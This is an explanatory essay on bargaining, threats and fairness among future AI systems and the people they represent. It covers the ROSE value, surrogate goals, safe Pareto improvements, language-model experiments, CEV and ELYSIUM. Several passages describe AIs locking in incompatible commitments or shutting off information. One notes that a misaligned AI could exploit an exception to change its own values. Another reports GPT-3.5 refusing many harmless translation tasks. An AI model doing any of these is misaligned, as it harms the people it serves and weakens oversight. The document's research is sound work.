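A rule that pays Bob nothing for refraining from a costless harm may also pay him nothing for providing a costless benefit. In one reader's example, Bob has baked some bread that he doesn't want, and he can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice owes him about a cent, even if she wants the bread badly and the ingredients cost him a dollar. If the bread is worth $5 to her, the CoCo value would give him $2.50.

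This is the same problem as the glazier and the window-breaker. Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change the game, so the rule treats Alice missing out on $5 worth of bread the same as Alice suffering $5 worth of damage. Unless someone first decides what Alice was entitled to, any rule that denies the blackmailer money also denies it to the baker.

The baker can protect himself by calling Alice before he bakes. He has not yet spent a dollar on ingredients and can still choose not to, so she has to offer him just over a dollar. If there is only an even chance that she will want the bread, she could promise to pay just over two dollars if she does. This covers his costs, but he still makes almost no profit.

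The result is different if the price is part of what both sides must agree on. If a seller values an object at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, the ROSE point is a price of $9, as under the Nash solution. This is halfway between the most the seller could hope to get, $13, and the least the buyer could hope to pay, $5. A designer could give honest traders a better deal by modelling trade as a bargain over prices, but a blackmailer would then want his demands modelled the same way.

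### Threats with conditions attached

The buttons in Diffractor's test destroy the same amount whatever the victim does. Real threats are usually conditional. A blackmailer, for example, threatens to do harm only if the victim refuses to pay. The ROSE value gives much less protection against conditional threats.

Suppose Bob has an object worth 10 to whoever owns it, which he can keep or hand over, and Alice has nothing. The ROSE value gives Bob 10 and Alice 0. It stays the same if Alice gets a button that destroys 100 of Bob's utility whatever he does. But suppose her device destroys 100 of his utility only if he keeps the object. If she moves first, she switches it on, and his best response is to hand the object over. If he moves first, he keeps the object, and she has no reason to use the device. She gets the object in one order and nothing in the other, so the ROSE value gives them 5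 each.

A device that destroyed a million would also get her only 5. In such cases, as Diffractor says, the gain from a threat is proportional to what the threatener hopes to get, not to how much it would hurt the victim. Once a weapon is frightening enough, this removes the incentive to invent a more terrible one. If both sides developed such devices, he expects each would have a roughly even chance of winning outright.

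That limit gives little protection if the threatener can demand money. Suppose Bob can commit to doing Alice 1,000 of harm unless she pays him 1,000, which she has. He can extract the full 1,000 if he moves first, but if she moves first, she pays nothing and he has no reason to hurt her. The ROSE formula therefore gives him 500, the same as the CoCo value. If he could threaten greater harm, he could demand more, up to everything she owned.

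A rule that ignored every conditional threat might have its own problems. In another reader's example, a burglar is strong enough to break into a home and take the owner's gold, but the owner can do the burglar great harm by defending it. The owner's threat to do so is also conditional, and most people would want the burglar to take it seriously. A rule would have to take into account who owns the gold to treat the owner differently from the blackmailer.

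Diffractor later said in a comment that he had found another rule, which provably withstands the kind of conditional threat that defeats the ROSE value. An earlier attempt had turned out to have the same weakness. He did not set out the new rule there and said it still needed a lot of work.

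## How a party can answer threats without rewarding them

A bargaining rule that ignores threats protects people only if their opponents have accepted it. If a blackmailer hasn't, the target needs a policy they can follow alone, and the simplest is never to pay. In the earlier example, Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If she knows he will refuse, she gains nothing by threatening him.

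Refusing to pay is expensive if the blackmailer presses the button anyway. Suppose that Bob would certainly face one demand for $1,000 if he were known to pay. Refusing everyone then costs him less on average only if fewer than one in ten of his possible blackmailers would press the button regardless. Some might press it because they enjoy the harm, and others because they committed to doing so before they learned of his policy.

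AI systems may be able to bind themselves more firmly than people can. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. Both demands cannot be met. Schelling described a similar problem, in which two bargainers' letters cross in the post. An AI could promise to back down if it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment, but that promise would give the other a reason to make one.

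### Refusing some of the time

Flat refusal also wastes deals when two parties honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky's alternative is to accept an unfair demand some of the time, but not often enough to make it pay. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units and get nothing without a deal. One thinks 50 each is fair, and the other demands 60. The first accepts with a probability just under 50/60, or five sixths. The demand then earns slightly less than 50 on average, so the other side would have done better to ask for 50. Larger demands meet with more refusals:

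| Units demanded | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Demander's average (just under) | Other party's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 |
| 75 | 67% | 50 | 17 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 6 |

Flat refusal would leave both parties with nothing in every row. The policy works with any standard of fairness, including the Nash solution and the ROSE value. Parties whose standards differ a little will still usually reach a deal, but they lose a lot if their standards are far apart. When one side demands 90, the two together lose about 44 of the 100 units on average. A party could reduce this loss by moving its idea of fairness towards the other's after each failure, but then a stubborn opponent would gain by holding out.

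The same method extends to threats. Suppose a threatener demands T and would lose c by carrying out the threat. If the victim pays with probability p, the threat loses money on average when

pT − (1 − p)c < 0, which means p < c/(T + c)

Alice demands $1,000 and would lose $500 by pressing the button, so Bob should pay with a probability just under one third. In the earlier game of Chicken, the fair result is 2 for each driver. A driver who commits to going straight gets 4 if the other swerves and −10 if they crash, so the other should swerve with a probability just under six sevenths.

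If Alice makes and carries out her threat anyway, Bob loses about $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refused and $1,000 if he always paid. The policy therefore has to benefit him mainly by deterring threats. Bob also needs a rough idea of what the harm would cost Alice, and she has to believe that he will leave the decision to chance. If he knows nothing about her costs, he has to refuse every time.

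Like flat refusal, the policy cannot deter someone who wants the harm. If Alice would enjoy the harm as much as receiving $700, she ends up $200 better off even when her threat is refused. A party with an all-or-nothing demand is also hard to deter. Getting 50 of the 100 units is worth nothing to it, so it will demand all 100 if there is any chance of getting them. Offering it a coin toss for all 100 might work, because demanding everything would then succeed slightly less often than the toss.

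### Threats that ignore the victim's response

Randomised refusal is meant to change what a threatener expects to gain. But a threatener may already have committed to a demand regardless of the response, like a stone with a threat written on it. Defenders of the policy would treat such a threatener like any other, because making an exception would encourage people to commit themselves in the same way.

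Yet any driver would swerve to avoid a boulder that had rolled onto the road by itself. The driver therefore has to ask whether someone put the boulder there because drivers swerve, which would make it a threat. This gives threateners a reason to disguise their commitments as facts of nature. Asking about the cause also doesn't answer the earlier objection that threatener and victim can each resolve to ignore the other. Victims might gain an advantage by cooperating with each other, but other differences could favour the threateners.

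*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how such a contest might unfold between two AIs. Each eventually commits to a program, a procedure that decides its demands and what it will do if talks fail. For example, a program might demand everything if it could prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accept half or more and fight over anything less. The bargaining phase starts once each AI knows the other's program.

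Before that point, an AI can commit to part of its program, for example by promising never to accept less than 50 per cent or handing later decisions to a successor. It can spend time thinking or developing better ways to prove its commitments. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns what its rival has done. An AI might close them because it wants to adopt a sophisticated policy that it can't yet prove it will follow. A rival that knows the AI won't hear about an early, aggressive commitment has less reason to make one. The danger is that the rival may reason the same way and stop listening too.

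The model assumes two parties whose commitments are fully credible and who have no private information. It does not assume that they commit at the same time, predict each other accurately or reach an equilibrium. It therefore allows for disasters such as both sides committing to demand 60 per cent, but it is qualitative and gives no probability for them.

Incompatible commitments don't have to destroy everything. One commenter on the model imagines two sides that each insist on 51 per cent. Each first destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. Such a commitment would make mistakes much less destructive between parties that only want the resource, but a hostile party might welcome the extra destruction.

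### Giving threats a harmless target

A party that refuses to give in to threats can still be harmed if someone carries one out. A surrogate goal is meant to make carried-out threats harmless. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that answers such demands for him, and he makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the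 agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she is $100 poorer and Bob has lost nothing.

Bob may still lose the market, because his agent gives in as often as before. If the agent took the new threat less seriously than the old one, Alice would go back to the advertisements. If it took both equally seriously, she would have no reason to prefer either, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the new threat. Alice also has to believe that the agent has the new goal.

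Once Bob has less to fear from refused threats, he may tell his agent to bargain harder, which would leave Alice worse off for cooperating. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might reassure her. The first is that Bob's side demands the same amount whether or not she cooperates. The second, which is stricter, is that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that she wouldn't cooperate. If his agent demands 60 per cent in either case, but would have demanded only 50 had it known she wouldn't cooperate, it meets the first condition but not the second. Which condition Alice should insist on is an open question.

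A substitute target works only if the threatener would not gain from carrying out the original harm. If Alice would enjoy the damage to Bob's business as much as receiving $40, $100 of advertisements would cost her only $60 on balance, so she would rather threaten to run them than to burn $100. Bob could adjust for this by making his agent fear the burning of $60 as much as $100 of advertisements. But if she would enjoy the damage as much as receiving $150, she gains by running the advertisements even if Bob has left the market, and burning money cannot substitute for them.

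### Improvements that are safe however the bargaining goes

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves no party worse off, however the bargaining then goes. Such a change avoids a common obstacle to agreement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the obstacle with Alice and Bob, who can either play Chicken or receive $5 each. Whether they should take the money depends on how they would have played Chicken, and each may expect to win and so prefer to play.

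Oesterheld and Conitzer first formalized the idea in 2022. In their framework, people have representatives play a game for them, without knowing how the representatives will play or even the probabilities of what they will do. The people can instead agree to give the representatives a different game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) defines the new game as a safe Pareto improvement if there is a known correspondence between the outcomes of the two games, under which nobody ever does worse in the new game and somebody does strictly better in at least one possible outcome.

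Oesterheld and Conitzer establish such a correspondence by making two assumptions. The first is that representatives never use a strictly dominated action, which is one that does worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. The second is that representatives play two games the same way if the games have the same structure once those actions are removed. The new game is then a safe improvement if each of its outcomes is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome of the old game, and at least one is better for someone. Nobody has to predict which outcome will occur to know that the new game is an improvement.

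*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a worked example based on the game of Chicken. The second driver has an extra option, conceding, which gives the first driver 8 and himself 0 whatever the first driver does. He would always do better by swerving, so he never concedes in the original game. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, more than any other outcome, which leaves a surplus the drivers could share.

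The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and to act on the combination. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", for instance, the second concedes and the first pays him 3, so they get 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery between a crash and both swerving, with a five in twelve chance of a crash. The payoffs are as follows:

| Choices (first, second) | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
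|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same strategic choice as before and should make it the same way. The agreement doesn't make the result fair, because a driver who would have bullied the other still gets 5, but that may be why a bully would sign it.

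In experiments with randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments like these made safe improvements more common and larger. They also let the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what the players write. With such contracts, safe improvements exist in essentially every game except constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Parties dividing the whole future might have no outsider to sell to. And if one party cares only about how badly the other does, the game can be constant-sum, in which case no safe improvement is possible.

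The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests another safe improvement, a simulated war. The parties make the same demands they would have made anyway, but if talks fail, they honour the outcome of the simulation instead of fighting. This could suit even two parties with all-or-nothing demands, because each would keep its chance of total victory and avoid the destruction. The loser would still need a reason to accept defeat, and a party that wanted its enemy's suffering more than the territory would not get what it wanted from a war.

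Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the case for safe improvements. Even if an agreement is better for everyone than what they would otherwise have done, one party may do better still with another strategy. A driver might prefer committing to dare over signing the agreement in the table if he thought the other driver would then swerve.

### When each party has reason to join

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when each party would choose a safe improvement for itself. In their setting, each party submits a computer program that can read the other programs before acting. Each party has its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about what the others will submit.

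In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants don't agree, the principals don't meet and both get 0. This can happen if each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

A program can reduce this risk by renegotiating. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies. If the result would be wasteful and the other program renegotiates too, each proposes an improvement, and they adopt it if the proposals match. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that with some program of this kind, a player expects to do at least as well as with its original strategy. The proof assumes that if the other program ends up not renegotiating, it treats the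 player's program exactly as it would have treated the original strategy. The player therefore loses nothing if renegotiation doesn't happen and can only gain if it does.

The players may still disagree about which improvement to adopt, and this recreates the original problem. In a second version, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for everyone. Otherwise, both programs follow their original strategies.

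A player can safely add certain fallback outcomes to its set, in which the other player gets no more than the larger of two amounts: what it would have got anyway, and its lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier. The other player would get that second amount by giving in completely, so the offer shouldn't encourage it to bargain harder.

The main theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently and can read the programs exactly. They can vary their actions continuously, for instance by using lotteries.
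- The shared rule never makes anyone worse off when the overlap gains outcomes that are all at least as good for everybody as its previous choice.
- A program that doesn't use this kind of renegotiation responds to one that does as it would to that program's original strategy. This holds for the programs players use and for those they think possible.
- Each player is certain that if it adds its fallback outcomes, the other will change its own set, if at all, only by adding some of those same outcomes.

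Suppose the players' programs are optimal given their beliefs but leave somebody with less than the lowest payoff they could get on the Pareto frontier. By the theorem, if every player adds its fallback outcomes, the new programs are still optimal given the same beliefs, and every player gets at least their own lowest payoff on the frontier. The theorem shows only that the additions don't hurt the players, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players choose the larger set when two sets seem equally good. In the meeting example, each principal is then sure of at least 1.

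The guarantee is weaker when parties are dividing resources. Suppose two parties with linear values each lock in a demand for 60 of 100 units, and a fight would leave each 20 units worse off than having nothing. The frontier runs from 100–0 to 0–100, so each party's lowest payoff on it is 0. The theorem therefore guarantees each party an outcome better than fighting, but not necessarily better than getting nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players in such conflicts may fail to do better than this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

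The guarantee may be worthless against a hostile party. If a blackmailer would gain nothing and lose something by carrying out his threat, outcomes in which he does so are not on the frontier. The victim's guaranteed minimum is then to hand over everything the blackmailer could demand. But if the other party most wants to torment the victim, the victim's guaranteed minimum is that torment, which is on the frontier because any change would make the tormentor worse off.

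The Center on Long-Term Risk has since found that the second version of the program offers the fallback outcomes even to an opponent that has become more aggressive, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's restraint looks like an easy fix, but it still needs to be checked formally. The Center also wants to know whether the results hold when one party commits first, or when parties can't verify how a program would have behaved in other circumstances.

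### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In one version the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in another it threatens to burn an equal amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. The model decides whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers for each threat.

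The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to answer threats to burn money the same way it answered ordinary threats. The third used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat and answer the translation. The fourth was a variant of the third that used a model trained specifically to translate.

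Fine-tuning came closest to making the models respond the same way to both kinds of threat. The three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers then used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to see whether the new goal affected other decisions. The models' choices shifted by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points with the three-step method and about 9 with fine-tuning. With the simple prompt, they shifted by slightly over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and over 10 if it didn't. The three-step method also had little or no effect on tests of general ability, so it looks like the best of the four methods. But GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

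These results don't show how the models would have handled threats without special instructions. In preliminary trials, some models seemed never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote the prompts to make the answers more varied and to discourage giving in to pointless threats. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old.

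More importantly, the experiment tested only whether the victim's agent would treat the substitute as a real threat. It could not test whether a threatener would switch to the substitute, because the threatener was part of the text and had no choice to make. The method also assumes that the threatener has no interest in the harm itself, so success would not show that surrogate goals protect anyone from a sadist.

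The Center on Long-Term Risk plans a different kind of test, for whether models carelessly give up the chance of a safe improvement. It will check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, misunderstand what a safe improvement is, or fail to gather information before a major decision. The tests will start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run them and which failures should count as unambiguous.

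Developers could also rule out safe improvements by accident. Suppose a company forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The centre suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult humans. The exception would need careful limits, because a misaligned AI could try to use it as an excuse to change its values in other ways. The centre expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how much it can learn about later models by studying today's.

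## Limiting who bargains and what may be bargained over

People who sincerely want others to suffer keep some or all of their leverage even when bargainers refuse threats, adopt surrogate goals or use the ROSE value. A designer can also address this problem before the talks begin, by changing which wishes count, what the parties may bargain over, or who takes part.

### Ignoring hostile wishes

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests changing which wishes the delegates in Parliamentarian CEV (PCEV) represent. The AI would ignore a preference about a person unless the preference counts as concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI considering it. The rule would protect everyone whose wishes the AI consults, including the fanatics who want everybody else punished.

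In the earlier example of 99 ordinary delegates and one fanatic, fear of the maximum punishment could push the others into accepting a lesser one. Under Cederborg's rule, the AI ignores the fanatic's wish to punish, so his delegate has no reason to vote for it. The delegate might instead vote to give him all the resources. If the others value that outcome at 0 and their own favourite at 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 to them, and they can turn down the lesser punishment. The fanatic still has his vote and his ordinary influence over everything else.

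The rule does much less to restrain parties that are indifferent to others. Someone who wants every galaxy for himself may have no preferences about his neighbours, even though they would lose everything if he won. He could still profit from their fear of the lottery, as the all-consuming party did when it got about 2.8 units instead of one. A blackmailer who wants only money may also have no hostile preference for the rule to ignore. Whether the rule stops him depends on whether the AI screens how delegates vote as well as what people ultimately want.

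Another possible fix is to keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for changes that leave nobody worse off. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that this would leave them with nothing to vote on, because among billions of people, somebody will be worse off whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing. He thinks a safe AI must give each person influence over which preferences about them it adopts, but that this alone would not make it safe.

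### Hard cases for the rule

Who is protected depends on which preferences count as being "about" someone. The fanatics in the original example want to hurt particular people, so Cederborg is probably right that any common-sense reading would protect their victims. Bob's case is harder because he objects to any AI that would leave heretics unpunished. Read narrowly, his preference is about the AI, so it counts, and the heretics are in danger again. One could instead treat any preference that would affect a person as being about her. That would protect the heretics from Bob, but it would also let someone block a neighbour's plan to build on a hill she likes to look at.

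The rule counts concern for someone's well-being even if that person rejects it. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture will save a heretic's soul, so the AI can stop him only if it has its own view of what is good for the heretic. The same clause could affect Dave, who wants to go on liking to crack his knuckles. If other people wanted to change him for the sake of his joints, the 2023 rule would apparently let the AI take their wish into account. In a later essay, however, Cederborg uses Dave to argue that an AI that gives people a real say over preferences about themselves would leave him alone.

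As Cederborg states it, the rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults, so it does not cover minds created later. A wish to create minds and torment them in order to hurt Steve would presumably count as a wish about Steve. But a sadist who wanted to torment new minds for his own pleasure could keep that preference, and anyone who cared about those minds would have a reason to offer him concessions to stop. Yampolskiy (2019) mentions proposals to include the interests of future people, potential people, animals and other sentient beings when combining human values. Someone would still have to judge what a mind that doesn't exist yet would approve of. Its approval afterwards proves little if its maker designed it to approve. The discussion of *everything is okay*, a story set in a utopia, raises a stricter rule that allows copies of people but no children, because the question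 of children is too hard to work out.

Real crimes may be the most awkward case. Suppose a woman wants the man who attacked her to go to prison, and he does not approve of the AI considering her wish. The AI could still lock him up because she and others want to be safe, which is a preference about themselves. But it would have to ignore any wish that he suffer because he deserves it, and plenty of people who are not fanatics have such wishes. An exception for deserved punishment would also allow the fanatics' wishes to count, because they believe that heretics deserve to suffer. People could agree in advance to laws that also apply to them, but those most likely to break the laws might refuse.

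### Malice and other external preferences

Economists and philosophers discussed which preferences should count long before anyone proposed PCEV. Harsanyi, who extended Nash's model of threats to many players, was a utilitarian who wanted society to satisfy people's preferences, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, a sadist is still a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count.

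Harsanyi's test depends on the motive, while Cederborg's depends mainly on the victim's approval. A fanatic who punishes heretics without malice, out of what he sees as duty, might pass Harsanyi's test but would fail Cederborg's. Someone who wants justice for a crime against them might also pass Harsanyi's test and fail Cederborg's.

Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what one has or does oneself, from external preferences, about what other people should have or do. External preferences can be hostile, such as a racist's wish that black people get less, or generous. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that counting their preference gives the swimmers' interests extra weight, so people's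 fortunes depend partly on how much others like them or their way of life.

Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that this isn't double counting. The swimmer and his admirer are two people with one preference each, and ignoring the admirer's preference would mean not counting him. In a bargain over the future, discarding every external preference would also lose many of the gains from moral trade, which come from preferences such as Victoria's concern for farm animals and Paul's for the poor. Cederborg's rule keeps more of these gains because it allows concern for a person's well-being.

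Pleasure in suffering may not be bad when nobody suffers. The utilitarian philosopher Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes that others exist and are in agony, and delights in it. He thought this universe better than an empty one. If he was right, an AI could let a sadist enjoy himself among characters that feel nothing. Under PCEV, this would satisfy a sadist who only wants the experience, but not a fanatic who wants real heretics to suffer.

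Dworkin doubted that ordinary politics could separate external preferences from personal ones, since a vote does not reveal the voter's motive. He therefore thought people needed individual rights to protect them from decisions that probably rest on contempt for them. An AI that could read people's wishes perfectly might be able to tell the two kinds of preference apart, but it would still have to decide which wishes to discard.

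### A separate utopia for everyone

A right can also be a territory that is exempt from bargaining. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggests giving each person a separate utopia. An AI advocate would work out what that person would want on reflection and build it with the resources available to that person. People could also pool their resources to live together. Most conflicts arise between people who live close to each other, so Roko expects separation to reduce the need for police. Baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and the use of a utopia as a weapon. Minds created inside a utopia would also have to consent enthusiastically to their creation.

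Cederborg's reply to Roko assumes that the AIs enforce all these rules perfectly, and describes a way to be cruel without breaking them. Bob again wants an AI that punishes heretics such as Steve. Bob's advocate creates OldSteve, a person Steve might have become in other circumstances and whom Steve regards as a version of himself. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. Nobody tortures him, but the advocate has designed his mind so that he suffers horribly anyway. The advocate can make many more like him and keep them alive for a long time. Cederborg thinks a rule against this trick would not solve the problem, because an AI cleverer than the people who wrote the rules could find tricks that no human would think of.

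Roko suggests hiding Steve's existence from Bob's advocate. But Bob already knows Steve, so this would apparently mean erasing Steve from Bob's memory. Cederborg points out that Bob would also lose his memory of every conversation about Steve, and the AI would then have to work out what this altered Bob wanted. The advocate might still detect Steve through his effects on other people. Roko acknowledges that an advocate unaware of Steve might create a similar person, OldEve, and mistreat her instead.

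Roko also doubts that informed consent provides a neat boundary, though he thinks it may be the best one available. He expects most people to want a utopia full of other people with themselves at the top, which leaves the others with less than the best life they could have. But banning the creation of companions who are content to serve their creator would deny them lives they would have enjoyed. Roko might add tests of how much of a mind's life is miserable. He also mentions Archipelago, Scott Alexander's imagined world of self-governing communities, where every child learns about the other communities and how to leave. But OldSteve already knows everything he needs to know and still believes it is his duty to exist.

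Under another of Roko's suggestions, anyone could stop a computation in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. Both sides' resources would be destroyed, so everyone would have a reason to negotiate first. Cederborg objects that this favours people who need very little. Suppose ten such people and nine people they dislike each have one unit. The ten could give up nine units to shut down everything the nine have, including the computations that keep them alive, and then live comfortably on the last unit. A majority of 55 per cent could do the same to everyone else, destroying 90 per cent of all resources and keeping the remaining 10 per cent. Satiable values usually make a party easier to bargain with, but under this rule they let a party be cruel to others while giving up almost nothing it values.

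Roko replied that a majority willing to hurt a minority would stop anyone from building ELYSIUM if the rules protected that minority. Cederborg disagrees, because a majority that would hurt people when doing so has no downside might not risk a fight for the chance to do it.

Cederborg would rather prevent the advocates from wanting to hurt Steve. He would give Steve influence over which preferences any AI adopts about Steve, and he argues that everyone could have this kind of influence at once. Steve can have a say over preferences about Steve while Bob has the same say over preferences about Bob, whereas two people who each controlled everything they cared about could easily want incompatible things. Roko thinks people would conflict more if they shared influence over a single AI's preferences than if they controlled separate places.

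Even completely isolating utopias from one another would not help people who care about what happens in other people's utopias. As with equal shares, they might still give resources to those who want to create Hell in exchange for their not doing so.

### Outlawing threats

Roko thinks a system like ELYSIUM would lose most of its value if it allowed threats, because people would go back to using force to get resources. He would ban threats to do something the threatener would not otherwise do. Most countries treat protection rackets this way, punishing the threat itself with a loss far greater than the threatener could gain. If Alice demands $1,000 and the authorities catch half of all threats, a fine of more than $2,000 makes her demand unprofitable on average, even if her victim always pays and she keeps the money. Roko would still allow protests in which both sides lose something, such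 as civil disobedience.

Cederborg replies that a ban on threats would not stop people who want the harm. They would most like their victim to give in, but they would rather spend resources on hurting him than leave him alone. If the law forbade them to threaten him, they would hurt him without a threat. The victim might then be worse off, since he could no longer avoid the harm by giving in. A ban on threats therefore also needs a ban on the harm itself, and people would have to agree on what counts as harm.

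Developers could instead build AIs that never make threats. But such an AI can lose heavily to rivals that do make them, just as Bob lost $4,750 by refusing on principle to use his button. The parties would probably have to adopt this design together and check that nobody had cheated.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt whether everyone would accept a legal system that prevents threats. Bargaining theory supports their doubt. In the earlier example, a threat raised one party's share from 50 units to 70. That party would lose 20 units under a ban, so it will want 20 units in return for accepting one. The parties would have to rule out threats before they could bargain fairly over whether to rule them out.

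An authority strong enough to punish any party would also be worth capturing. Whoever controlled it could threaten everybody else, or use it to ban things that hurt nobody. Under majority rule, a future majority might see no point in what a minority values most, and ban it. Forethought compares this to the way most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which from a hedonist's point of view are arguably the best goods money can buy.

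Such bans might not reflect anyone's considered judgement. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people may vote to show loyalty to their group. They add that a procedure that gives everyone what they want can produce a very different result from one that pools everyone's best guesses about what is right. Protected domains could shield unusual goods from the majority, but they would also shield cruelty unless somebody distinguished between the two.

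### Leaving fanatics out

The bluntest remedy is to exclude uncompromising parties from the bargain. The case for it is strongest when a few people want everyone else to suffer. If the one fanatic in a hundred had no delegate, nobody would have to fear his vote, and the other 99 could settle their differences as usual. Exclusion would also keep out Bob, whose preference about the AI might get past Cederborg's rule. The case for excluding someone who just wants a lot is weaker, since his values may be unusual without being cruel.

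However, excluded people may fight. Yudkowsky argues for consulting all of humanity partly because it gives people less reason to fight over who controls the AI. Althaus and co-authors very roughly estimate that 6 to 12 per cent of humanity could count as fanatics. Probably only some of them would want an AI to punish everyone else, but a group that size could do a lot of damage.

How hard an excluded group would fight depends on what it would get without fighting. For example, a group with linear values and a 5 per cent chance of seizing all 100 units expects 5 units from a fight, so it has a reason to start one if exclusion leaves it with nothing. If the others let it keep 6 units but gave it no vote, it would do better to accept them. A group with an all-or-nothing demand would see no value in the 6 units and might fight anyway.

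Someone also has to decide who counts as a fanatic. People can hide their views, and sometimes, like Jeff the animal advocate, they don't know what they would want after reflection. An AI that could extrapolate everyone's wishes might identify people like Jeff, but its designers would still have to decide how much cruelty or certainty is too much. Someone who looks willing to compromise today might refuse once they are rich enough to satisfy their limited wants.

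The label "fanatic" is also easy to abuse. If ten parties share 100 units equally, each gets 10. If nine of them exclude the tenth as a fanatic, each gets about 11, and eight of them could then exclude the ninth. Even sincere people can exclude others wrongly. Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), a famous defence of religious freedom, denied toleration to atheists on the grounds that oaths could not bind them. Each exclusion also makes it less likely that any remaining party holds the correct moral view, which is one of Forethought's worries about concentrated power.

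Rawls gave the best-known account of whose agreement is needed. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he sought principles of justice that people with very different religions and philosophies could accept, but he required agreement only from those whose doctrines were reasonable. Reasonable people, in his sense, offer fair terms and keep to them if others do. They also accept that thoughtful people can disagree about the deepest questions, so they do not use the state to impose their own answers. For Rawls, a just society does not change its principles to suit unreasonable doctrines, and it may have to contain them.

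People with unreasonable doctrines still kept their rights. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that a tolerant society should restrict an intolerant sect only when it has good reason to fear for its own security or for free institutions. A parliament of values could likewise give fanatics a protected share and the same legal rights as everyone else, but no vote on how others live. That would give them less reason to fight than complete exclusion would. But someone who believes God's law binds everyone is unlikely to accept a test that requires him not to impose it.

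Margalit focuses more on the deal itself, and in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) he calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one that treats people with systematic cruelty and humiliation. He thinks nobody should ever make such a deal, even for peace, though he accepts many others that give up some justice for peace. The heretics' agreement to the lesser punishment would surely be rotten. But if they refused it while the lottery remained the fallback, they would expect a small chance of something far worse. An absolute ban on rotten deals is therefore much easier to accept if the designer also changes the fallback.

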